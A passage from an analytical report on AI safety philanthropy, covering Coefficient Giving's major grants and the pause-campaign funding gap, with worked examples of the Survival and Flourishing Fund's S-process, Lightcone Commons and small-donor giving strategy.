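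Berger and Oehlsen say they still support people who disagree with them and with each other. They point to two groups they funded that studied whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, at the research institute RAND, found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Coefficient Giving also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's views on AI risk.

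These are good examples of open-mindedness, but they are easier cases than METR and PauseAI. Two studies that reach opposite conclusions can both be useful, because comparing them helps to settle a question of fact, whereas two campaigns that press a government for opposite policies may cancel each other out. A funder can support every side of a scientific argument while backing only one side in a political dispute.

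The move towards commissioned projects also gives more weight to what staff believe. Under what Berger calls the marginalist approach, a funder pays for anything that meets its standard of cost-effectiveness, whichever strategy it belongs to. He wants staff to take more responsibility for solving whole problems, as Lewis Bollard has done for farm animals, but he warns against treating grantees as subcontractors who carry out the funder's plan.

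Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, who were among the people best placed to question such a plan, left in 2025 after years of work on big-picture AI strategy. Berger was glad that other organisations now do this kind of thinking, but he felt a growing need for people at Coefficient Giving who could turn it into grant decisions.

### What the recent grants assume

Coefficient Giving sorts its AI work into three "pillars": visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do, safeguards are technical and policy measures to prevent the worst outcomes, and capacity is the supply of people and institutions. These categories describe what a grantee does, but not which strategy the grant is betting on. The table below lists the main condition that each of several recent grants and programmes seems to depend on.

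| Grant or programme | Amount | What has to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for technical research proposals, 2025 | $40M planned | Some of 21 research areas yield methods that developers use |
| Resolution, 2026 | $108M, plus $52M with conditions | Rigorous alignment research, sped up by AI, keeps pace with the companies |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | over $70M for two years | Developers adopt ways to work safely with models they can't trust |
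| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68M for three years | People in power act more wisely when they have good public data on AI |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | $10M to start | Leading mathematicians can make progress on AI safety |
| Project Tailwind, 2026 | $200,000 to over $200M per grant | Capable founders can build safety institutions that AI still lacks |

The request for proposals was the most deliberate attempt to spread technical funding widely. According to Berger, Coefficient Giving had seen that better AI models were making safety experiments easier, so money and talent had become the main constraints. The request helped raise its technical giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants that averaged under $800,000.

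The Resolution grant is larger than all of those combined. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an attempt to do theoretical and experimental alignment research at a speed closer to the companies', using AI to do part of the reasoning. Getting from the first conversation to a confirmed grant took six weeks. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now.

Coefficient Giving limited its risk by making almost a third of the money depend on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. A small part of the rest is for grants to researchers elsewhere, and Resolution also plans to pursue several connected lines of research. But a mistake by Resolution's leaders could still affect much of the $160 million at once, whereas the 2025 grants went to many research groups with their own ideas.

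Resolution could be useful even if it fails to find a reliable method, because its other stated aim is to discover evidence and obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Such findings would give campaigners for a halt a much better argument than they have now. The grant is therefore less opposed to PauseAI's strategy than it looks, although the findings would help only if they came before the dangerous system did and somebody acted on them.

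Redwood's work on AI control would be most valuable if Resolution fell short. The two grants therefore hedge each other on the technical question, but both depend on developers using the results. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put Redwood's grant at $36 million, about half of the two-year figure that Coefficient Giving reported. The two numbers may cover different periods or different grants.

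Epoch AI compiles public data on AI progress, including the computing power that goes into it. It needs less help from the companies than Redwood does, and regulators, investors and protesters could all use its data. The new grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave Epoch over the previous four years.

Project Tailwind is Coefficient Giving's public call for founders, so its effect on the spread of strategies depends on who applies and whom the staff choose. *Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. The comparison suggests a hope that similar institutions could let the AI industry operate despite its dangers. But the *Frequently Asked Questions* invites founders to propose ideas not on Coefficient Giving's list, as long as they directly address catastrophic risks from AI. Grants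 start at $200,000 for exploring an idea for 9 to 18 months, so staff can test an unfamiliar approach cheaply before deciding whether to give it $20 million.

The known amounts don't show how Coefficient Giving divides its AI budget among strategies. Resolution, Redwood and the mathematics institute together account for at least $240 million, which suggests a heavy emphasis on technical research. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples to illustrate its growth, and some of the grants cover several years. It also doesn't divide its expected total for 2026 by strategy.

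Many grants would be hard to classify even with a complete list. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, a set of tests for whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A company can use the results to improve its safeguards, a government can use them to write rules, and a campaigner can cite them as a reason to stop AI development. Grants to MATS are even harder to classify because the strategy they support depends on what its alumni decide to do. Some will strengthen safety teams inside the companies that other alumni want to restrain.

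### The OpenAI grant

In 2017 Coefficient Giving recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. This was an unusually direct way to engage with a lab, since the grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would help oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The grant bought no shares because OpenAI was then a nonprofit.

Coefficient Giving said at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, and that the case for the grant depended on it. If OpenAI became one of the most important AI developers, a board member who took catastrophic risks seriously might influence decisions that no outside researcher could. Karnofsky would also learn how such a company worked. Coefficient Giving disagreed with some of OpenAI's early thinking, particularly its emphasis on distributing AI widely, and saw a chance to influence how that thinking developed.

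Coefficient Giving's $30 million mattered more to OpenAI then than it would now. It was close to what Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) notes that the Resolution grant is around four times what Musk gave OpenAI in its nonprofit days, which puts his contribution at roughly $40 million.

Critics objected that the grant gave money and respectability to an organisation trying to build the dangerous technology. They also worried about Karnofsky's independence. Coefficient Giving had disclosed that he shared a house with Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI and advised Coefficient Giving, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister.

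OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left and founded Anthropic, a competing AI company. Daniela had by then married Karnofsky, who left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Coefficient Giving, joined the board that year and was among the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

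A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* called the grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and asked Coefficient Giving to reflect publicly on what went wrong. The money probably did not make a large difference to OpenAI's growth, as the harshest version of this criticism assumes, since Microsoft's first investment alone was more than 30 times as large. It is clearer that the partnership failed in its purpose, which was to use a board seat to give somebody concerned about safety real influence when it counted. In 2023, the directors could not uphold their most important decision.

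Some lab engagement may still be a good bet. METR and Redwood examine companies from outside, can publish what they find and have no duty to help a company prosper. But the OpenAI grant shows how one bet can restrict others. While Coefficient Giving's executive director sat on OpenAI's board, the organization would have had trouble supporting a serious campaign to shut OpenAI down.

### What Good Ventures leaves to others

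In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several kinds of work that Coefficient Giving had been supporting. Those closest to AI safety included many right-of-centre think tanks, research on whether digital minds could have feelings, outreach to high-school students, and much of the rationality community, a network of writers and researchers centred on the website LessWrong. Moskovitz's public explanation was broadly that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, in addition to the money they cost.

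Coefficient Giving's funding decisions sometimes depend more on its donors' preferences than on the quality of the work. In 2025 it wrote that its staff sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chose not to pursue, such as conservative groups that might do influential work on AI policy.

Other gaps result from staff judgment. Coefficient Giving has judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals, to be below its standard. It has also treated nuclear security as less cost-effective on average than direct work on AI. A donor who trusts Coefficient Giving's researchers would have less reason to fill these gaps than the ones Good Ventures left for its own reasons.

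The boundary has become less clear since 2024. According to Manifund, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Moskovitz backs. Moskovitz evidently doesn't object to everything that people in the rationality community do with money. He may be more comfortable when someone else chooses the grantees and takes responsibility for them.

### How outside money could do two to five times as much good

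Besides donor preferences, Coefficient Giving cited three reasons for the two-to-fivefold advantage it claims for outside donors. First, some groups need money from a particular kind of donor. For example, a group working on European policy needs European funders. Second, other donors can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to expand technical research, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had supported some of that work in the meantime. Third, it thought the whole field was short of money, and estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large.

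The last of these reasons can't explain the multiple by itself, because if the whole field is underfunded, Good Ventures' next dollar should also do a lot of good. An outside dollar does more good only if it can fund something Good Ventures can't, or if it changes what other donors do.

Many grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Coefficient Giving says that with such targets, one outside dollar can let Good Ventures give about one more. Suppose a dollar spent by the grantee does 1.5 units of good, while Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit elsewhere. The outside dollar adds 1.5 units, and the Good Ventures dollar adds 0.5 because it does 1.5 units of good instead of 1. The total is 2 units. If the grantee does 3 units of good per dollar, the total is 5. Matching could therefore produce the full range of 2 to 5 even if the grantees were only 1.5 to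 3 times as good as the marginal grant.

Groups that Good Ventures won't fund get no such match. One rough outside estimate is that groups Good Ventures had left or turned down could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and that in a Survival and Flourishing Fund round they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high. This supports the lower part of Coefficient Giving's range.

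Coefficient Giving has also sometimes given a group less because another funder had supported it. In comments on the Open Philanthropy report on 2023, a reader relayed one group's account of this. The group had received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund while Coefficient Giving was considering its application, and Coefficient Giving then agreed to cover the group's smaller budget, minus the $200,000. The reader had first accused Coefficient Giving of going back on a promise, but apologised after learning that the other grant came before the agreement. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that it would be wrong to reduce a grant by the full amount of another funder's contribution after agreeing to fund something.

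If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have paid for that whole budget, the outside money didn't increase it but freed $200,000 for Coefficient Giving to spend elsewhere. The donor was then in effect funding Good Ventures' marginal grants, and the multiple was 1. Whether an outside donor gets 5 times the value or no advantage therefore depends heavily on how Coefficient Giving responds.

Coefficient Giving was also recruiting donors when it gave this range, and it published no calculation with it. The range dates from October 2025, before the AI budget nearly tripled. If opportunities had stayed the same, and Karnofsky was right that ten times the money does about twice the good, that increase would have cut the value of the last dollar by about half and so doubled the advantage of a neglected grant. But Coefficient Giving says it is finding many more good opportunities, and other funders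 are expanding too, so the multiple could have risen or fallen.

### Why campaigns for a pause are missing

Coefficient Giving's recent accounts of its AI giving name no group that mainly campaigns for a pause. It funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for several years, but mainly for technical research, before the institute began arguing for a halt. It also funded the Center for AI Safety, which published a widely reported statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement did not include a demand that any company stop developing AI.

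In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded area in AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates used to work full-time in grassroots advocacy and wrote the post partly to raise money for such groups, so this is a supporter's judgment. Even so, the grants to PauseAI US and Resolution differ so much in size that cost-effectiveness alone could justify the gap only if funders thought very poorly of the campaigners.

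Coefficient Giving does not object to movements or public pressure in general. Berger counts its early support for the campaign to build more housing, and the drive to make companies treat farm animals better, among its biggest successes. Those campaigns succeeded partly by organising people and pressing companies to change, as PauseAI hopes to do.

Coefficient Giving's views about AI are a better explanation. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen argue that safety and progress at their best strengthen each other. In their companion essay on AI, they also say that democracies should keep their lead over authoritarian countries, that regulation should be proportionate to the danger, and that AI safety must keep support from both American parties. These views are compatible with favouring an international halt that covers China, but they make a halt look like a large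 sacrifice and a protest movement look like a threat to the political support that other grantees need.

The donors may have their own reasons to avoid funding a campaign against AI companies. It would attract the kind of controversy that Moskovitz said he wanted to avoid, and Good Ventures' holdings in such companies could make it awkward to fund. Staff could also have looked at particular campaign groups and found them weak. The public evidence doesn't show how much each reason matters.

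Coefficient Giving is willing to pay for some things that a pause would need. For example, its grantmakers want somebody to build technology for verifying agreements, which could show whether a country was secretly training a forbidden model. That technology would make PauseAI's strategy more valuable. Funding the tools without a campaign for a pause makes more sense if governments might decide on a halt for their own reasons, such as after an accident, than if they will act only under public pressure.

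Other donors have trouble interpreting gaps like this one. A commenter on the *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* post, who had sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations, including METR, that he thought could each use another $10 million. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that a group might not have received the money because it was seeking other donors, didn't meet the standard for additional funding, had found new uses for money since its last grant, or was awaiting review. Sometimes staff also had private information that made them doubt a group. Another reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant, because the fund's evaluators would want to fill some of these gaps but not others.

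## Funding what at least one evaluator strongly favours: the S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the S-process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender finds acceptable. It warns that the resulting grants don't represent the group's average opinion. A project with an unusual strategy needs less agreement here than at Coefficient Giving, where it needs a grantmaker who likes it, a reviewer who approves it and donors willing to pay for it.

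The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $2 million in its first round, in late 2019. The totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus the 2025 round, come to roughly $146 million, including $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a sister programme that ran alongside one of the 2023 rounds.

### How a round works

The S in S-process stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained the algorithm when it announced the results of a round with six recommenders, and its core has changed little since.

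Each recommender starts by drawing a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how the value of each additional dollar falls as the grant grows. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has served as a recommender four times, said after his first round in 2021 that a recommender sets the value of the applicant's first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends between those points. If the curve is a straight line and the applicant could use $1 million, a dollar given after the first $500,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar.

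Only the relative values of a recommender's own scores matter. A recommender who multiplies every score by 100 gains no influence, because the software never compares one person's scores with another's.

The simulation then gives each recommender a share of the budget. Simulated recommenders take turns, each giving the next $1,000 to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves. Each grant also moves the applicant along the other recommenders' curves, so two recommenders who like the same project don't both pay for the same need.

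The recommenders look at the provisional result, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each recommender directs. In 2021 the recommender with the most money directed about twice as much as the one with the least. The funder can also adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

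### Two opposed projects and a shared one

Suppose two recommenders control $0.8 million each. Each has a favourite project and values the first dollar given to it at 10, with the value of each further dollar falling in a straight line to zero at $1 million. Each thinks the other's favourite is harmful and would score it at −10. Both like a third project, a piece of research, and value its first dollar at 6, with the value of further dollars also falling to zero at $1 million.

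Both recommenders fund their favourites first. Once each favourite has $400,000, another dollar for it is worth only 6, the same as a dollar for the research, so each recommender divides the remaining money between their favourite and the research. In the end, each favourite has about $620,000 and the research has about $360,000. Another dollar to any of the three would then be worth about 3.8 to anyone who supports it.

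This follows the published rules. In 2021 the software had no way to record harm, and Mowshowitz proposed adding negative scores. The rules published since then don't mention them. Negative scores wouldn't change the outcome here, because a recommender wouldn't fund a project they scored at either zero or −10.

If the funder averages the scores instead, the result depends heavily on whether the software records harm. When it does, the average of 10 and −10 is zero for the first dollar, so neither favourite gets anything and the research receives the full $1 million it can use. If the software records harm as zero, the average for each favourite starts at 5, and each gets about half a million dollars. The last column of the table shows each outcome's total value as either recommender would judge it, assuming that every $1 million spent on the rival's project does 10 units of harm.

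| Method | Each favourite | Shared research | Unspent | Value to each recommender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S-process | $0.62M | $0.36M | $0 | −0.1 |
| Average, harm scored as −10 | $0 | $1M | $0.6M | 3.0 |
| Average, harm scored as zero | $0.51M | $0.59M | $0 | 1.2 |

Each recommender thinks the S-process result is slightly worse than giving nothing, because the other's favourite project does slightly more harm than their own favourite and the research do good combined. Both would prefer to fund only the research, but neither has a reason to stop funding their favourite unilaterally, since the other would continue funding theirs. A funder who thinks each recommender is equally likely to be right should also fund only the research.

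The method does much better if each recommender thinks the other's favourite is useless rather than harmful. The same funder could then expect about 6.1 units of good from the S-process and 6.3 from averaging, a loss of only 3 percent. So using the S-process to support several strategies sacrifices little expected good when the experts disagree about which ones will work, but it can sacrifice a lot when each side thinks the other is making things worse.

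If the software averaged scores and accepted negative ones at face value, a single recommender could sink any project by entering −1,000. Nobody could tell whether that number was an honest estimate, since the recommenders don't share a scale. The S-process keeps one recommender from blocking a project this way, which protects both unusual projects and harmful ones.

### Whether a recommender can veto a grant

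A recommender can't formally block a grant that someone else wants to make. The process had some kind of veto at first, according to a machine-written abstract of the *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*, but the abstract doesn't specify who held it.

By 2021, a recommender who objected to a grant could keep it off the public list but could not block the funding. Mowshowitz and the other recommenders unanimously gave up that power because they wanted the list to be complete and worried that people would take a failure to object as an endorsement.

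Recommenders can now publicly disendorse a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it. In the 2025 round, Ovelle Bio received $667,000 despite two asterisks, and Zig Zag Technology received $30,000 despite one.

Informal pressure can be more effective. Mowshowitz recalled that in 2021 several organisations that had been likely to get funding missed out after other recommenders argued that they were harmful. Recommenders could also have issued an ultimatum in an extreme case, though nobody did. One person can therefore get a disputed project funded, but may have to resist colleagues who try in good faith to talk them out of it.

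An application can be rejected before any recommender sees it. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a speculation grant, a quick award from one of a group of speculators chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Recommenders can add applications that no speculator approved, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that this is rare and that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

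Speculation grants also get money to projects months before the main round ends. Each speculator has a budget, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund adjusts through what it calls impact futures. If the S-process later recommends money for a group, the fund pays back the budget of the speculator who funded it. This rewards speculators for predicting what recommenders will like, but also gives them a reason to avoid projects that are unlikely to win a recommender's strong support.

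In 2024 the fund also set up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants on its own initiative, without requiring a proposal.

### The 2025 round

Twelve recommenders took part in the 2025 round, which Tallinn funded alone. Six worked in the Main Track, three in the Freedom Track and three in the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track was set up to resist concentrations of authority, and the Fairness Track focuses on ways AI can empower people who have little power. The fund expected to distribute $34.92 million, including $0.59 million in speculation grants that had exceeded the final recommendations.

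The fund also created a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's. It therefore allocated a tenth of the money by averaging, which the S-process otherwise avoids.

| Source of recommendations | Recommenders | Expected | Recommended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | 6 | $6M–$12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–$4M | $1.80M |
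| Synthetic Mean Recommender | simulated | no figure | $3.58M |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender directed about $4.7 million, a Main Track recommender $2.5 million and a Fairness Track recommender $0.6 million. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, so he evidently favoured some much more than others. The track names are a poor guide to where the money went. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that recommenders had crossed track boundaries so often that the distinction lost much of its meaning.

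The grants to METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) show how the process treats opposed strategies:

| | METR | MIRI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main Track | $192,000 | $46,000 |
| Freedom Track | $265,000 | $1,561,000 |
| Fairness Track | $15,000 | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $76,000 | $0 |
| Total | $548,000 | $1,607,000 |

METR had moderate support from every source. The three people in the Freedom Track accounted for 97 percent of the recommendation for MIRI, which wants an international halt. If each grant had needed support from a majority of the twelve evaluators, MIRI might have received very little.

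The Main Track's low figure for MIRI probably overstates opposition among its recommenders. Two of the six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Under the rules Mowshowitz described, people can't fund a group if they have a conflict of interest, although others can fund it in their place. The Synthetic Mean Recommender's zero is also hard to interpret. If the simulation counted the $1.6 million MIRI was already getting, the average curve could have started high and still led to no additional funding.

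These grants show what the recommenders thought an organisation should get in total, but not who should get the next dollar. To find that out, the Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the simulation with larger budgets and published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With another $5 million to distribute, METR would have gained $220,000 and MIRI $30,000. With another $15 million, METR would have gained $1.21 million, more than any other group listed, and MIRI $160,000. Judging by their curves, the recommenders gave METR much higher priority for additional money, although MIRI had received almost three times as much as METR.

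The method has done less for public campaigns to halt AI. The published list for 2025 includes neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US. In late 2023 Lightspeed Grants, which used Tallinn's money but a separate group of recommenders, approved $20,000 for PauseAI and $118,900 for two other projects seeking a moratorium. The S-process round held alongside it gave none of the three any money. Campaigners may not have applied in some years, or they may have lacked the one strongly favourable recommender that the method requires.

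### Making other donors part of the decision

More than a quarter of the money recommended in 2025 came as matching pledges, which Tallinn would pay only if the recipient raised money elsewhere. Most of MIRI's grant, $1.392 million, depended on MIRI raising the same amount from other donors by the end of the year. METR had until the end of September 2026 to find matching donations for $428,000 of its grant.

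Applicants choose a matching rate from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. The software increased the evaluations of applicants who accepted pledges, to account for the outside money they would have to find.

The fund introduced pledges to attract new donors and make its grantees less dependent on the S-process. The pledges also make it harder for a single enthusiastic evaluator to get a project funded, since outside donors have to support it too. That could prevent some bad grants, but it favours groups with good fundraisers and existing supporters over neglected ones.

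### The 2026 round

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It set aside $14 million to $28 million for the main round, which had the same three tracks. It set aside another $2 million to $4 million for each of three theme rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. The last theme covers technologies that might help people keep up with AI, such as ways to increase intelligence.

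The theme rounds have their own recommenders and applicants, and work more like Coefficient Giving's buckets. Someone decides in advance that a cause should get a few million dollars, and the S-process chooses among projects within it. The fund scheduled the theme rounds' recommendations for the end of November 2026.

The main round came to $63.13 million, more than twice the upper estimate. The original announcement named only Tallinn as the funder, and Moskovitz joined later. The late 2023 round had also had more than one funder, including the Future of Life Institute.

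The recommenders' time did not grow to match. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that recommenders faced more than 200 applications and that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the load. The fund expected about 30 hours of work from each recommender. At that rate, the twelve planned recommenders would have directed an average of about $175,000 per hour. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long.

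### How applicants and recommenders can play the system

In his account of his 2021 round, Mowshowitz explains how the curves reward applicants who ask for more. Suppose two groups do equally good work. The first dollar to each is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the group could use. The money runs out when the next dollar to any applicant is worth 4. A group that could use $200,000 then gets $120,000, while one that persuades recommenders it could use $400,000 gets $240,000. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't correct enough.

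He listed other ways to improve an application, though he didn't recommend them as ways to do good. Applicants did well if they fitted a familiar category, could point to simple achievements, knew the right people and avoided anything that made recommenders uneasy. Busy recommenders relied heavily on reputation, and most of that round's money went to groups with explicit links to effective altruism. These habits work against the purpose of the S-process, because applicants with unusual strategies are likely to lack a familiar category and well-connected friends.

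Mowshowitz also thought there was too much money for the available projects in 2021. An applicant then needed only one recommender who thought a grant was better than saving the money for a later round. By 2026 he saw much better opportunities and would happily have recommended far more funding than the budget allowed. When money is scarce, a recommender has to prefer a project to many other good ones, so weak or mildly harmful projects are less likely to be funded.

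Recommenders can also game the process. In the example with two opposed projects, suppose one recommender pretends that the shared research is worthless. That person's whole $0.8 million then goes to their favourite project. The honest recommender has to pay for the research alone, and gives $0.55 million to their own favourite and $0.25 million to the research. The dishonest recommender's favourite gets $180,000 more than if both had been honest, and the other two projects get less.

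Mowshowitz says people did their best to be honest and thinks attempts to game the system are easy to spot. Tallinn can also give less money to a recommender he distrusts or decline to invite them back. These protections depend on a small group of people who want to keep one another's respect, and may weaken as more strangers take part.

### A recommender's complaints and the organisers' reply

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by a Main Track recommender in that year's round, praises the basic idea of letting several people compete for the funder's trust but calls the fund's version bad. He complains of buggy software and inexperienced recommenders, several of whom he considers predictably poor choices.

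Some recommenders also misunderstood their own curves. One experienced recommender had set the marginal value of funding to reach zero by $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed some of the curves after the critic objected. A recommender who suspected he was that person agreed with the criticism but thought the numbers had made more sense in context. The critic believed that matching pledges confused recommenders even more, and that several had probably left the default settings in place.

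This is a serious problem for a method that turns curves directly into grants. A committee member who votes for a grant at least knows its size. Even so, the critic guessed that the fund's grants did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same budget.

The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process, disputed several details. He said recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide the work among themselves. According to the edit log, the software had truncated or reverted four of the critic's notes, and the organisers offered to help restore them. Speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May, so many applicants didn't have to wait five months for their first money. He argued that a shorter application form would attract more careless proposals and leave less time for the good ones.

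He accepted that the software often fell short and promised to interview recommenders about improvements. His published corrections didn't address the complaint about who had been chosen.

They also did not address the complaint that matters most for opposed strategies. The critic wrote that the fund had tried confusing eligibility policies, some of which aimed to keep "advocacy" projects from taking a large share of the money. Such a policy overrides the principle of the S-process, since even an enthusiastic recommender may be unable to fund a campaign. A donor may have legal or political reasons for such a limit, but it makes the portfolio less diverse on the question that divides PauseAI from METR.

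### One donor's control

Before Moskovitz joined, Tallinn supplied nearly all the money and influenced almost every stage of the process. In 2021 he chose the recommenders from a list of candidates, looking for varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, and settled the final group partly at random. The fund and its funders now draw up the list of candidates together.

Recommenders are also supposed to keep Tallinn's wishes in mind. Mowshowitz, in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, described the job as judging each charity by Tallinn's charitable goals. But the fund's own description, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, says recommenders are free to support work outside the funders' priorities and sometimes will.

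Tallinn can also overrule the S-process. In 2023 it recommended $223,000 for a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by the physicist Max Tegmark, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million. The fund considers this freedom an advantage, since donors may learn things during a round that its formulas don't capture.

Tallinn therefore decides how much the recommenders' disagreements affect the grants. He has let them matter considerably, since otherwise MIRI and METR would not both have done well in 2025. His control also has an advantage over the usual arrangement, in which a foundation's employees advise the donor. Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the S-process software, argues that such employees share a reputation and tend to present a united front to the donor. Recommenders who compete for a donor's trust have more reason to point out one another's mistakes.

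### Lightcone Commons

Habryka opened the method to more funders in July 2026 with a platform he described in *Lightcone Commons*. Donors can join if he trusts them with confidential applications and there is a substantial chance they will give at least $50,000 in the coming round. In the first round, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which also makes grants to reduce risks from AI, were each to add about $2 million to the money from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

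Funders and evaluators (the platform's term for recommenders) each submit a "funding order", which sets out how they would spend money if nobody else were giving. Funders can include evaluators in their orders, or choose every grant themselves. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. For example, if one has $9 million and the other $1 million, they pay $90,000 and $10,000 towards the first $100,000. If only the smaller funder wants the project to have $150,000, that funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

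No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. With equal budgets, the two recommenders in the earlier example would get the same result as under the S-process, $0.62 million for each favourite and $0.36 million for the research. But the platform shows funders in advance where everyone's money would go, so two donors about to pay for opposed campaigns could agree to fund the research instead. They would have to arrange this themselves, because the software doesn't suggest such deals.

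Lightcone Commons also removes several of the fund's requirements. Applicants don't need a speculation grant, evaluators can ignore applications outside their expertise, and nobody has to attend meetings. It plans to run rounds every three months instead of once a year, and has no special tracks or separate formula for matching pledges. Mowshowitz, who signed up as an evaluator, welcomed the chance to concentrate on areas he knows.

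That freedom means an application outside everyone's specialty may get no careful reading at all. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 percent. The evaluators' fee pays for work that the fund's recommenders have struggled to fit into 30 hours, but it also gives evaluators a reason to favour spending over waiting.

Funders can bring their own evaluators, but Habryka personally selects the rest. A donor who joins without a trusted adviser will therefore choose among people whom Habryka or another funder already trusts.

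Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Lightcone Commons has since announced that the round's grants are decided. The first round's total was probably well above his estimate, since Manifund put the platform's giving for 2026 at $45 million and the second round isn't due to finish until January 2027.

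## Individual donors who back one strategy or several opposed ones

Lightcone Commons is open to donors who might give at least $50,000 in a round. Someone giving $10,000 a year has much less help choosing between groups like METR and PauseAI. But a small donor usually loses little by picking a single strategy, which simplifies the choice.

### Why small donors can concentrate

Coefficient Giving thinks it can make sense for smaller donors, or donors with strong convictions, to focus on one area. It was writing about whole causes, but the reasoning also works within AI safety, because a small gift hardly changes the value of a project's next dollar. If ten times the money does about twice the good, as Karnofsky guessed for large sums, then adding $10,000 to a $1 million budget lowers that value by about 0.7 percent. A donor who thinks one group is even 1 percent better than the next best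 would therefore do the most good by giving it the whole $10,000.

Other donors also fund a variety of strategies. Suppose funders spend 1 percent of this year's $1.85 billion on campaigns for a pause, and a donor thinks the right share is 5 percent. By that standard, the campaigns are $74 million short. If the donor gives only 5 percent of a $10,000 donation to the campaigns, the other $9,500 goes to work the donor thinks already gets too much money. Giving the campaigns the full $10,000 brings overall funding closer to the mix the donor wants.

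### How one gift displaces another

A gift to a popular group can lead a large funder to give that group less. Coefficient Giving reportedly did this after one group received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The donor then in effect funds whatever additional grant the large funder makes with the freed money.

Suppose $10,000 does 3 units of good at a popular testing group and 2 at a neglected campaign, while the large funder's marginal grant does 1. If there is a 90 percent chance that a gift to the testing group just frees the funder's money for its marginal grant, the gift is worth an expected 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 units. The campaign is then the better choice, even though the donor rates it lower, as long as nobody else would have funded it. The two gifts are equally good when the chance of displacing the funder's money is 50 percent.

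Displacement is therefore a reason to fill gaps, but some gaps exist because other donors considered a project and disliked it. Michael Dickens, who has written a report for the research group Rethink Priorities on AI policy and advocacy, publishes his donation decisions each year. A commenter on his *Where I Am Donating in 2024* told him that PauseAI US was especially bad at avoiding actions that could backfire, and that donations to it did net harm. If that is true, the lack of other funders should have discouraged him from donating.

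The Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes its matching pledges will encourage applicants to raise money more widely. Tallinn (2025) wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he wanted this because competition for the fund's money was becoming ridiculous. A donated dollar that unlocks a pledge is worth more than an ordinary dollar, but not necessarily twice as much, because the applicant might have found enough matching donors anyway and Tallinn can give an unclaimed pledge to someone else.

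### Reasons to spread anyway

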